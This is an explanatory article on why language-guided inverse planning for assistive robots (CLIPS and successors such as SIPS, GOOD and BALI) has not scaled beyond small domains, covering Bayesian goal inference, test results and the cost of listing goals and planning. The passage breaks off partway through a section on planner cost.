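# Why language-guided inverse planning has not scaled beyond small gridworld domains

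## What language-guided inverse planning is and where it has been tested

Language-guided inverse planning lets a computer infer what a person wants from their actions and words. An ordinary planner takes a goal and produces actions that reach it. Inverse planning starts with the actions someone has performed and infers which goal would have led a planner to produce them. The language-guided version also treats the person's words as evidence, using a language model to estimate how probable those words would be under each goal. It is intended mainly for assistants, such as household robots, that have to help someone without knowing exactly what that person wants.

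A person and a robot are in a maze full of locked doors. The person says, "Can you pass me the red key?", but there are three red keys, and the request doesn't specify which one. A human helper could usually work it out from where the person has been heading, because only one of the keys would make sense for someone going that way. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) used this example to introduce CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search) in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. CLIPS chooses a key by inferring which goals would explain both the person's movements and the request. It is still the best-known system of its kind.

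### From mazes to sentences

Inverse planning is older than large language models. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as a theory of how people interpret one another's behaviour. They showed 16 volunteers animations of a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals, stopped each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. Their computer model estimated the same likelihoods. For each goal, it calculated how probable the dot's moves would be if the dot were taking roughly the shortest route there. It then combined those probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

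The best version of the model, which allowed the dot's goal to change along the way, correlated at 0.97 with the volunteers' ratings. That figure slightly overstates the model's advantage, because a simple rule that used only the dot's latest move reached 0.96. In most of these mazes, the latest move was enough to infer the goal. The full model did better in trials where the last few steps fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier route distinguished them.

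Baker and colleagues anticipated the problem of size, writing that running a planner in reverse requires the ability to search "a potentially very large space of possible mental state interpretations". Their experiments used only the maze, but they also sketched how the approach would apply to a restaurant kitchen, where a cook fetching two eggs could be making either a frittata or a soufflé.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that infers a person's goal step by step while they are still acting. The algorithm models people as replanning as they go, so it can extend each hypothetical plan when a new action arrives instead of starting over, and it can account for someone who makes a mistake and turns back.

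Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues added language three years later, in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023). Their program observed a human and a robot and inferred which of four gems the pair was trying to reach. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, supplied the probability of the human's instruction. Across 20 scenarios, the program's answers correlated at 0.965 with those of human observers. Before anyone had moved, a single instruction raised the average probability the program assigned to the correct gem from 0.25 (chance) to 0.64. CLIPS turns this observer into a participant that has to help.

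### How CLIPS gets from actions and words to a goal

CLIPS contains a simplified account of how the person came to act and speak as they did, and it reasons backwards through that account.

In CLIPS, the person first picks a goal, g, from a list that CLIPS also has. Before seeing any evidence, CLIPS gives every goal the same starting probability, called the prior. In the maze, each goal also comes with four possible sets of costs, since some people would rather do the work themselves and others would rather leave the unlocking to the robot. Each hypothesis combines a goal, a set of costs and the plan that follows from them, so four gems give 16 hypotheses.

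Next comes a joint plan, π. CLIPS assumes that the person plans for both parties, as if the two of them were one team with one mind. Real cooperation is messier than that. The assumption spares the program a regress, though, in which the robot models the person, who is modelling the robot, who is modelling the person. Formally the plan is a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to every possible next action in every situation. CLIPS uses a Boltzmann policy, in which better actions are exponentially more probable:

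π(a | s) ∝ exp(−β · Q(s, a))

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, and Q(s, a) is the estimated cost of reaching the goal if the team starts with a. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. An action whose Q is one unit higher than the best action's is about 2.7 times less probable when β is 1, and about 20 times less probable when β is 3. In the maze, a planner estimates Q by searching ahead from the current situation within a fixed search budget. It runs a new search for each hypothesis as the situation changes. This part of CLIPS, the actor model, supplies the likelihood of each action, which is how probable the action would be if a given hypothesis were true.

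The person then acts on the plan, expecting the robot to do its share, and may speak at any point. CLIPS assumes that what they say expresses a command, a short formal summary of a few actions from the joint plan, such as the robot handing over a red key. A language model, prompted with a handful of example commands and matching sentences, gives the probability of the actual sentence for each command that the plan allows, and CLIPS adds these probabilities up. In this speaker model, the language model only estimates how likely a person with a particular plan would be to use these words. It does not infer what the person wants or decide what the robot should do.

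Bayes' rule puts the pieces together. After some number of steps t, the probability of a goal and its plan is

P(g, π | s, u, aʰ, do(aʳ)) ∝ P(g, π) × ∏ₜ P(uₜ | sₜ, π) × P(aʰₜ | sₜ, π)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The right side is the prior, multiplied at every step by the likelihoods of the person's utterance u and action aʰ. (The full version has another factor for how the world responds to actions, but it is the same for every hypothesis and cancels out.) The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so CLIPS computes the right side for every hypothesis on its list and divides each result by the total to get the posterior. The answer is exact, given the assumptions, because CLIPS goes through the whole list.

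The robot's own actions, aʳ, appear on the left inside a do( ), a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causation, and have no likelihood on the right. The joint plan covers both parties, so it does assign probabilities to the robot's actions, and an outside observer such as the one Ying and colleagues built is right to use them. But a robot that used them would be treating its own behaviour as evidence about the person's goal. If it had stood still so far, it would shift probability toward goals for which the person needs no help, because the plans for those goals best fit a motionless robot. It would then have a reason to keep standing still. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that earlier work on cooperative inference had this flaw. The do( ) removes it by marking the robot's actions as interventions that the robot made for its own reasons, which are not evidence about the goal.

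This small example uses invented inputs to show the arithmetic. There are four gems, with one hypothesis for each. The person has walked some distance and then asked for the red key.

| Gem | Prior | Likelihood of the walk | Likelihood of the sentence | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.73 |
| Blue | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.07 |
| Red | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.18 |
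| Green | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.02 |

Yellow and blue tie at 0.40 each based on the walk alone, while yellow and red tie at about 0.45 based on the sentence alone. Yellow reaches 0.73 when the two are combined because it is the only one that does well on both. The likelihoods of the sentence are tiny because any exact wording is improbable, but only their ratios affect the result, since CLIPS divides by the total. If the language model had scored the sentence at 0.01 instead of 0.002 for blue and green, yellow would have ended at 0.53.

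Once it has a posterior, CLIPS picks the action with the lowest expected cost, weighting each hypothesis by its probability. This can differ from the best action for the likeliest goal. In one maze problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. CLIPS assigns a higher probability to the blue gem being the goal than the green one. One door offers the most efficient route to the blue gem but would put the green one out of reach. The other leads to both gems, and CLIPS opens that one. A variant that drew a single goal at random from the posterior and planned for it chose the riskier door 66% of the time.

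### The two test domains

Most of the evidence for CLIPS comes from a gridworld maze called Doors, Keys & Gems. The person wants exactly one of four coloured gems. Each key opens a door of its own colour and disappears after one use. The robot can collect keys, unlock doors and pass keys to the person when they are next to each other, but it cannot pick up gems. Both can see the whole map.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems in this world. In each one, the person takes some actions and gives a single instruction, and the robot must infer the goal and help. They limited the person to one instruction because a second would have made the goal obvious. The problems cover several ways in which people say less than they mean. Sometimes the person asks for one red key when the route to the gem needs two. Sometimes they say "this" about one of two doors that are equally close. In other problems,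 they announce their own next move along with the request, or the evidence fits three gems and the robot cannot tell which one is the goal.

The other domain is VirtualHome, a simulated household, with 25 problems. In a typical problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The robot has to infer that three of each are needed. The problems fall into three scenarios. Preparing food has six possible goals (three salads and three stews), while setting the table and serving drinks have twelve each. Ten of the problems contain more than one instruction, because the longer goal lists left ambiguity that a second instruction could resolve.

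Those lists seem even shorter because much of what the robot has to infer is how many people to serve. The twelve table-setting goals are three kinds of setting (plates alone, plates with cutlery, plates with cutlery and bowls), each for one to four people. The twelve drinks goals are wine or juice, with or without something to eat, for one to three people.

In both domains, CLIPS worked from a description in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which states the objects, the possible actions, and the conditions and effects of each action. It did not process images or audio. The code that Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues released has a folder for each domain containing this description, the problems, and the accompanying actions and utterances. The researchers wrote the utterances themselves, modelling them on how people had talked in exploratory studies.

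### What the tests found

The main measure is the probability that each method gave to the true goal, averaged over the problems.

| Method | Doors, Keys & Gems | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Language alone | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions alone | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | no test |
| People | 0.67 | no test |

The language-only and actions-only rows show CLIPS with one kind of evidence removed. A uniform guess among the four gems would score 0.25, so in the maze the person's movements alone revealed very little about the goal, and the instruction provided most of the information. Adding the movements to the instruction still raised the score by about 0.2 in the maze and by more in the household. A perfect score of 1 was impossible because some problems were designed to leave several goals equally plausible.

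The figure for people comes from 100 participants in the United States, who each saw 15 of the maze problems and ticked every gem they thought likely. Ticking boxes is less precise than stating a probability, so the gap between 0.67 and 0.74 probably means little. The pattern of answers is more informative. CLIPS correlated at 0.93 with the participants' average judgment about the goal, compared with 0.85 for the median participant.

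Better inference made CLIPS more helpful. In the maze, it nearly always chose the right keys and doors, with a precision (the share of its choices that were right) and recall (the share of the right choices that it made) of 0.97 each. A baseline that interpreted the instruction literally, ignoring where the person was going, had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.54 in its better version. In the household, CLIPS had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.87, so it fetched everything the person needed and sometimes things they didn't need.

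Part of this advantage comes from timing. In the main tests, CLIPS and its stripped-down versions fixed their estimate of the goal at the last instruction and did not update it based on what the person did afterwards. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let them keep updating, the precision of the version that used actions alone rose from 0.43 to 0.88 in the maze. Its plans had been 68% longer than those of CLIPS and were now 15% longer. In the household, they were 3% longer. A robot that can watch for long enough will often work out someone's goal from their actions alone, but an instruction lets it do so early enough to be useful.

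A more serious limitation of the helpfulness results is that the person receiving help was a program. It followed a prepared plan to the true goal until the robot's actions upset that plan, then switched to a near-optimal joint plan for the same goal. If the robot seemed ten times more likely to be acting at random than following a joint plan for the true goal, the program stopped cooperating and continued alone. The simulated person therefore planned jointly and almost optimally toward one fixed goal, which is very nearly what CLIPS assumes people do. The 100 human participants only judged finished scenes on a screen and never worked with the robot.

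CLIPS showed some weaknesses even with this cooperative partner. In one household problem, the robot and the simulated person fell into a livelock, a loop in which both kept acting without making progress. In one maze problem, the person made poor moves for their actual goal, and CLIPS inferred a different goal and confidently helped with that instead.

The GPT-4V row comes from a November 2023 preview of OpenAI's model for text and images. The model received the rules of the game, the instruction and a single still image of the maze, with no worked examples. Its score of 0.29 is hard to tell from chance, and its choices of keys and doors were right less than half the time. Most of its errors came from misreading the image, such as naming keys that were not there and missing which gems were behind which doors. Its reasoning about what a key is for was sound, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested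 that a language model might do much better with a symbolic description of the maze, like the one CLIPS had from the start. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how well one early model read images than of whether language models can infer goals.

A later experiment fits that reading. In *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) described 25 of the CLIPS mazes to GPT-4 in text and gave it 55 new instructions, some clear and others ambiguous, incomplete, impossible or irrelevant. GPT-4 got 75% of the actions right, and 95% when the prompt also included H. P. Grice's norms of cooperative conversation, which are that speakers should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. These scores can't be converted into a probability on the true goal. The first author did the scoring, and GPT-4 described its moves in words because it was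 bad at finding routes. But GPT-4 clearly did far better than chance in mazes where GPT-4V had seemed to fail.

### What would have to grow

Language-guided inverse planning has already been tested outside gridworlds. CLIPS did well in VirtualHome, which has rooms, cupboards and crockery. But the list of possible goals was still short, with six to twelve goals in VirtualHome and four gems in the gridworld. In both domains, the researchers wrote the list and made sure that it included the true goal.

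Later work has gone further by giving up parts of the method. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) class CLIPS-style inference among methods that need a fixed set of goals. They tested their own cooking-assistance system, BALI, in one setting with 30 known goals and in another with no list of goals. BALI uses a language model to propose goals and score how well each one fits what the person has done and said. It still plans the robot's next moves, but it does not use a planner to work out how a rational person would have acted under each goal, the calculation at the core of inverse planning.

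Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledged that going through every hypothesis "breaks down once the space of possible goals, plans, and commands grows sufficiently large". In an ordinary kitchen, all three would grow together. Someone or something would have to supply a list of goals long enough to contain the true one, and the planner would have to estimate costs repeatedly for every goal as the person moves. Each plan would allow many more commands, and the language model would have to score the sentence against all of them. The ratios between its scores would have to be accurate enough to separate hundreds of similar candidates instead of a few.

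Scaling up would require broader models as well as more computing time. The PDDL description of the world, which people wrote by hand in both test domains, would have to cover whatever objects and actions the person might use. The actor model would have to allow for cooks who forget the salt, change their minds or do things in an odd order out of habit. The speaker model would have to handle remarks unrelated to the next few steps of a plan, which make up most of what people say in most kitchens.

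## Listing the possible goals

CLIPS can calculate an exact posterior because it goes through a complete list of goals, which takes little computing with four gems or twelve table settings. A program could instead consider only a random sample of goals, but two runs on the same evidence might then give different answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote their algorithm to work either way, and used the full list in their experiments to avoid this sampling noise.

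The full list also makes errors easier to trace. The right gem is always on the list, so when CLIPS favours the wrong one, either the evidence was misleading or one of the models of the person is wrong.

### How fast the list grows

VirtualHome has only twelve table settings because every guest gets the same items. At a real table, one guest may not want soup and another may already have a fork. If there can be anywhere from zero to four each of plates, forks, knives and bowls, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations, or 624 without the empty table. Each additional type of item multiplies the total by five.

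| Types of item | Possible table settings |
|---|---|
| 4 | 624 |
| 6 | 15,624 |
| 8 | 390,624 |
| 10 | 9,765,624 |

The work for each goal stays the same, so running time grows in proportion to the number of goals listed. That number grows exponentially with the number of things in the kitchen. Other uncertainties multiply it again. In the maze, for example, four gems and four possible sets of costs made 16 hypotheses. In VirtualHome, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoided this multiplication by using a single set of costs and adjusting the speaker model to allow for requests that a perfectly efficient planner would not make. The number of commands that a sentence might express also grows, and they were referring to this growth when they wrote that listing everything "breaks down".

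Most of the ten million table settings are absurd, such as four forks and no plates, and a human helper would never think of them. The proposed solutions all rely on this and try to identify the few goals worth considering.

### When the true goal is missing

Listing more goals slows inference, but a list that is too short may omit the person's actual goal. An omitted goal has a prior of zero, so under Bayes' rule its probability stays at zero whatever the person does. Suppose someone wants three plates and two bowls. None of the twelve settings in VirtualHome matches, so a robot with that list would never consider this goal, however long it watched.

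The posterior does not show whether the right goal is missing from the list. Suppose the list has two goals, both wrong, and the person's behaviour has a likelihood of one in a million under the first and one in ten million under the second. CLIPS divides each likelihood by the total, so the first goal gets a probability of 0.91 and the robot confidently helps with it. The total before the division is lower than it would be if the right goal were listed, but no fixed threshold can reliably show that a goal is missing, because any long series of actions, and any exact sentence, is improbable even under the right goal.

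Every CLIPS test problem had the true goal on the list, so those tests can't show how much that matters. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, come closer to measuring it. They gave a language model 30 multiple-choice questions, treating the answers as goals. Each question had five choices, each reworded four times to make 20 candidates. The model compared the candidates in pairs, and the one it ranked highest was right every time. When they removed the choices and had a model write ten candidates for each question, accuracy fell to 33.3%. Other methods without the choices scored between 26.7% and 36.7%. The best of these asked directly for the answer, so ranking candidates no longer gave any advantage.

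Quiz answers are an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and the score does not distinguish between failing to generate the right answer and ranking it too low. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that generating the right goal can be much harder than recognising it.

### Tracking a few goals at a time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested replacing the full list in CLIPS with a particle filter, which tracks a small, changing set of weighted hypotheses (the particles). *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) applies one to a game called Block Words, in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks into a tower and guesses the word they are spelling. The word can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell, which allowed between 145 and 807 words in each of the paper's 16 scenarios.

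After each move, the program does the following:

1. It proposes N new words, based on what is on the table.
2. For each new word, it runs a planner from the start of the game and works out how probable all the moves so far would be if that word were the goal.
3. For each word it was already tracking, it multiplies the weight by the likelihood of the latest move.
4. It draws N words at random from the combined set, favouring those with higher weights, and drops the rest.
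5. It merges any duplicates.

The program proposes goals using a simple statistical model of which letters tend to go together in English words. If the person has put "n" on top of "g", the model can complete the tower as "song". This is fast because the program never has to search through the dictionary. The same idea would apply in a kitchen, where someone who has boiled a kettle may well be about to make tea. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such partial achievements subgoals.

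The planner is meant to catch proposals that look natural but don't fit the person's behaviour. In one example, the person stacks "i" on top of "n" and "k", and the program proposes "pink". The person then puts "t" on top of the "p" block. "Pink" still looks plausible from the letters on the table, but someone spelling it would not have covered the "p", since they would have to move the "t" off again. The move has a low likelihood under "pink", so the word loses most of its weight and will probably drop out in the fourth step.

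A correction is also necessary because the program proposes some words far more often than others. Without it, a word would gain probability just for being easy to think of. The program therefore starts each new word g with the weight

w(g) = P(g, plans, moves) / Q(g)

The numerator is the joint probability of the word, the plans and the moves under the model of the person, and Q(g) is the probability of proposing that word. Two words that explain the moves equally well might each have a numerator of 0.001. If the program proposes the first word 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time, their weights are 0.002 and 0.1. Multiplying each weight by how often the program proposes the word gives 0.001 for both, so the weights cancel the bias in the proposals on average.

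A single run can still go wrong. With only a few particles, the rarer word is usually absent, and when it does appear it has 50 times the weight of the other. In one scenario, the person was spelling "chump", but the early moves also fitted "jump" and "hump". A filter with two particles generally missed "chump" until the last of the 12 moves, as did most of the human participants. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability two moves earlier, despite its low prior as an uncommon word. A particle filter still gives an overlooked goal a probability of zero, but it can sample that goal again after every move.

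### Hundreds of goals in real time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the filter with exact inference over every possible word, and with the proposals alone, without planning. They ran everything on a laptop, using breadth-first search and A* in the planner. Breadth-first search is faster, but A*, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, gave more accurate results in these tests.

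| Method | Particles | Seconds per move | Probability given to the true word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, breadth-first | all words | 7.31 | 0.153 |
| Exact inference, A* | all words | 37.95 | 0.186 |
| Particle filter, breadth-first | 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 |
| Particle filter, breadth-first | 20 | 0.44 | 0.173 |
| Particle filter, breadth-first | 50 | 0.95 | 0.178 |
| Particle filter, A* | 2 | 0.32 | 0.186 |
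| Particle filter, A* | 20 | 2.14 | 0.204 |
| Particle filter, A* | 50 | 4.73 | 0.203 |
| Proposals alone | 20 | 0.001 | 0.147 |

The probabilities are low partly because they are averages over the whole game, including the opening moves, when many words still fit. With 20 particles, the filter was about 17 times faster than exact inference and at least as accurate. The approximation can be more accurate probably because exact inference is exact only relative to a model of the person, and the filter's bias toward finishing words already on the table adds something true about how people play.

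Exact inference over the ten-item table settings would take more than a day per move if it ran at the same speed per goal as the breadth-first version did here.

Using more particles hardly changed average accuracy but made the results more reliable. With two particles and breadth-first search, the standard deviation of the probability given to the true word was 0.218, which is larger than the average. It fell to 0.069 with 20 particles and 0.049 with 50. An assistant helping someone gets only one run, so it would need the larger particle counts.

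The planner helped much more when the proposals were bad. With good proposals, it raised the score from 0.147 to 0.173, using 20 particles and breadth-first search. When the program completed a randomly chosen tower instead of focusing on the latest move, the proposals alone scored 0.070 with 50 particles, and the filter raised that to 0.160. This is encouraging for messier settings, where the proposals will probably be worse than in a spelling game.

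Zhi-Xuan and colleagues were mainly interested in how people solve the problem. They had 100 participants play eight scenarios each and measured how much their guesses overlapped with each method's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter scored 0.33 to 0.36, somewhat closer to human guessing than exact inference at 0.31 or the proposals alone at 0.30 to 0.32. People's overlap with one another was only 0.44, but that was still higher than the filter's score, so the filter missed plenty.

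These results are the best published support for a broader claim in Zhi-Xuan's doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025). The thesis presents Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the step-by-step algorithm from 2020 that the Block Words program extends. According to the abstract, SIPS runs faster than real time "while scaling to hundreds of possible goals". The abstract gives no figures, but the claim is fair for tasks like Block Words, which has 145 to 807 words and a filter that usually needs less than a second per move.

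The claim covers actions only. In the *Thesis Defense* announcement, Zhi-Xuan describes the result as inferring human goals "from actions" and treats language models as a further addition. CLIPS, which uses language, was tested with at most twelve goals.

Block Words also depends on a proposal method that works for little besides spelling. The method uses hand-written rules about which tower to complete and about when someone is moving a block just to reach the one underneath. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hoped to get equivalent knowledge for other domains from large language models. In the grant proposal *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, Zhi Xuan (2025) credits SIPS with a 100-fold to 1,000-fold speed-up over earlier methods of goal inference. The proposal lists a paper on "domain-general open-ended Bayesian goal inference" as a first-year milestone, so a general version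 was still to come.

### Asking a language model for goals

A language model already contains much of the knowledge that a general proposal method would need, such as what people tend to cook with oats and fruit. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) uses one in GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), a system tested as a grocery shopper and as a simulated household robot. GOOD talks to the user and keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary English. The language model adds goals to the list and removes those that no longer fit the conversation. To score a goal, GOOD prompts the model to play a person who has that goal, then measures the probability the model assigns to the user's actual words.

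Ma and colleagues handled missing goals by adding an entry called "Unspecified Goal" to the list. For this entry, the model plays a person without being told what they want. If the person's words are more probable under this entry than under any listed goal, the list probably lacks the real goal, and GOOD prompts the model for more. Suppose the list contains cocoa and noodles, and the person says, "I'd like something refreshing." Neither goal makes the sentence more probable than it is under "Unspecified Goal", so GOOD generates new ones. CLIPS has no such measure of how probable a sentence would normally be.

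The alarm has been tested only on multiple-choice questions where the right answer was on the list. Adding the entry lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 93.2% with the language model that GOOD uses, so it causes few false alarms. The test did not measure how often GOOD detects that a goal is missing. It might do this poorly when the list contains a goal similar to the right one. If someone wants a gluten-free chocolate cake and the list has only "chocolate cake", most of what they say will fit that goal quite well.

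Keeping a list of goals didn't clearly make GOOD more helpful. Human raters judged its shopping baskets and household actions and saw no significant improvement over a version that kept no goals and worked only from the conversation. GOOD beat a version that kept a list but asked the model directly which goals were most and least likely. The study was small, with 13 ratings for shopping and 19 for the household robot, and a language model played the person in every conversation.

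In the 2025 version, Ma and colleagues allowed for goals that change and accumulate. Someone might start by asking for cake ingredients, then settle on a vanilla cake for 12, then remember that it can't contain dairy. GOOD now tracks sets of goals, and the language model judges which of two sets fits the conversation better. GOOD then uses the share of comparisons that a set wins in place of its probability, although this share is not a probability. Ma and colleagues tested this version on shopping, household tasks and programming. In each domain, at least one configuration of GOOD did as well as or better than systems that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it. This is a generous standard because GOOD had several configurations that could meet it. Language models also simulated the users again and did most of the scoring.

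Neither version of GOOD observes the person's actions, so it could ask someone in the CLIPS maze which red key they meant, but it couldn't infer this from the direction they were walking.

### Adding actions, and asking questions

In BALI (Bidirectional Action-Language Inference), the cooking assistant from Ghose and colleagues, a language model sums up the cooking so far in one sentence after each step, then proposes dishes and scores them against both the person's words and their actions. The robot looks a few moves ahead and scores each of its possible actions a using the sum

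S(a) = Σ w_g F_g(a) + Σ w_l F_l(a)

F_g(a) is how relevant the action is to the dish g, F_l(a) is how relevant it is to the preference l, and the w's are adjustable weights. A second language model supplies the relevance scores. Because the sum covers every plausible dish, an action that would be useful for several of them can score highest even when the robot doesn't know which one is right. For example, the robot might fetch pasta before anyone has mentioned the sauce.

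Ghose and colleagues tested BALI in 967 simulated runs. In each run, a cook made one of 30 recipes for pastas, stews, salads, oatmeals, smoothies or parfaits. The recipes took 23 steps on average. The cook began by stating two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast". In the main setting, the robot did not have the list of recipes. A mistake was any step the robot took that the recipe didn't need. The table also shows how often the right dish was the robot's top guess and how often it was among the top three.

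| Method | Mistakes per run | Best guess right | Right dish in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 56.4% | 87.3% |
| Larger language model alone | 11.4 | 45.4% | 74.9% |
| Actions alone | 11.8 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| GOOD (2024 version) | 13.4 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| BALI, no questions | 4.9 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 3.1 | 78.9% | 98.9% |

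Without questions, BALI made far fewer mistakes than GOOD, but its best guess was right barely more often. Its advantage therefore probably came from having the right goal among its top three guesses more often and from choosing actions that suited several dishes at once. In this comparison, GOOD chose the robot's next action based only on its most probable goal and ignored what the cook had already done. So part of the difference in mistakes comes from how the two systems act on what they infer.

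Asking questions helped most in identifying the dish. With the same small model, it raised the accuracy of the best guess by almost 18 percentage points, and the robot asked only about two questions per run. Questions reduced mistakes by less than one per run, and switching to the larger model reduced them by about one more. Ghose and colleagues also report that, with questions, the robot's last wrong guess came within the first 6% to 7% of a run. That is hard to reconcile with a best guess that was wrong at more than a fifth of the steps, so the accuracy figures are safer to rely on.

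BALI decides whether to ask a question by comparing its uncertainty with a penalty for interrupting. It measures uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p(g) log p(g), which is zero when one dish is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when n dishes are equally likely. The robot asks when H is greater than C × log n, where C is the penalty. With one dish at 0.85 and three at 0.05, H is 42% of its maximum, so the robot asks only if C is below about 0.42. C is high just after a question, then falls steadily to a minimum and stays there until the next one. When the robot does ask, it picks the question whose answers would reduce the entropy most on average. For example, "Warm or chilled?" is a good question if the candidates are oatmeal and a parfait.

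The answer also goes back to the language model that proposes dishes, so the model can add a dish that wasn't on the list. But the entropy only covers dishes the model has already proposed. If the model is confident about the wrong ones, the entropy is low and the robot has no reason to ask.

The simulated runs probably understate this problem. The robot had no list of recipes, but the recipes were ordinary dishes that a language model would readily suggest. The cook never made a mistake or changed their mind, and took turns with the robot. When Ghose and colleagues gave BALI the list of 30 recipes, the mistakes fell from 4.9 to 1.9 without any questions. Adding a bank of example action sequences for each recipe reduced the mistakes to 0.12, and to zero with questions. A list is still very useful where someone can write a complete one.

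Speed is another obstacle. In three demonstrations with a real robot arm, BALI took 12 to 14 seconds per step, even though it used the small language model and looked only two moves ahead. A 23-step recipe would therefore involve about five minutes of waiting. Ghose and colleagues suggest that considering fewer actions and reusing earlier scores would help. The three participants came from the researchers' own group, and one noted afterwards that the robot had started blending a smoothie when it should still have been fetching ingredients.

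### Proposing goals from what is in the room

A robot can sometimes come up with possible goals without a conversation. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), people steer a robot arm with a joystick while a language model proposes goals, such as "open the oven", from a description of the objects in view. The robot infers which goal best matches the person's joystick movements and gently helps with the steering once its confidence in that goal exceeds 80%.

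Fu and colleagues have a rule for deciding when the list is long enough. They ask the language model for many proposals at once and group together those that mean the same thing. They then apply the Good-Turing estimator, a statistical method for judging how much of a population a sample has missed:

coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed exactly once) / (total number of proposals)

If many goals have come up only once, there are probably others that haven't come up at all. The robot stops asking for proposals when coverage reaches 0.95. With 40 proposals, for example, it would stop if only two goals had come up exactly once. It discards those two and gives each of the others a starting probability based on how often the model proposed it. The list can therefore be longer when a scene offers more possibilities.

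The rule estimates how much of the language model's repertoire the robot has seen, but the person may want something outside that repertoire. If the model proposes the same three goals 40 times, coverage is 1, whether or not any of them is right. Fu and colleagues therefore added a second check. When the person pushes the joystick away from the direction that every listed goal would require, the robot stops helping and returns full control. It also tells the language model that its goals didn't fit, so that the next proposals can be different. This check still misses an unlisted goal if it lies in roughly the same direction as a listed one.

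Twelve people tried the system on a real robot arm, and 11 of them preferred it to plain joystick control and two other assistance systems. They finished tasks about as fast and as successfully as with the joystick alone, but spent less time steering. In the scene where the robot began with no relevant skills, they had to do the whole task themselves the first time. The robot learned from that attempt, and by the third everyone succeeded. Real people provide a better test than a simulated user, but the goals were much smaller than making dinner, since each was a single action on a single object.

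### Which parts of the method survive

Each of the open-ended systems gives up the planner's predictions of the person's actions, the evidence from their words, or both.

| System | Source of the goals | Planner predicts the person's actions | Uses the person's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | fixed list from the researchers | yes | yes |
| Block Words filter | letter statistics | yes | no |
| GOOD | language model, from the conversation | no | yes |
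| BALI | language model, from words and actions | no | yes |
| Fu and colleagues | language model, from the scene | no | no |

BALI looks ahead only to choose the robot's own actions. Fu and colleagues keep more of inverse planning, because they compare the joystick input with what each goal would require. They use short programs written by a language model in place of a planner.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketched a particle filter in which a language model proposes goals and commands, and Bayes' rule corrects for how the proposals were made. The correction requires Q(g), the probability that the model would propose a particular goal, which is harder to get from a language model than from letter statistics. A model can express one goal in many ways, such as "pasta with tomato sauce" and "red-sauce pasta", and Q(g) has to include all of them. A smaller version of this problem arose in the Block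 Words program, which could reach the same word by completing different towers and used an estimate that is right on average. GOOD and BALI make no such correction, and Fu and colleagues use the frequency of the proposals as the prior. In those systems, a goal that the language model is more likely to propose can start with an advantage that evidence from the person's behaviour has to outweigh.

Each new goal also requires the planner to go back over earlier moves. If "chump" first comes up after the tenth move, the program has to work out how someone spelling "chump" would have played the moves already made before it can give the word a weight. The Block Words program saves time by reusing earlier calculations, but considering a new goal generally takes more computation in longer tasks.

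## Planning for every hypothesis at every step

A shorter list of goals means fewer runs of the planner, but each run can still be expensive. CLIPS needs a planner because of how it defines the likelihood of an action. Written out in full, its Boltzmann policy is

π(a | s) = exp(−β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(−β · Q(s, b))

where the sum covers every action b that the person could have taken. To interpret a single step to the left, CLIPS has to know how much it would cost to reach the goal after stepping left, and also after stepping right, up or down, or standing still. The step is strong evidence for the yellow gem only if the alternatives would have made that gem more expensive to reach.

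Each of these costs has two parts:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + V(s′)

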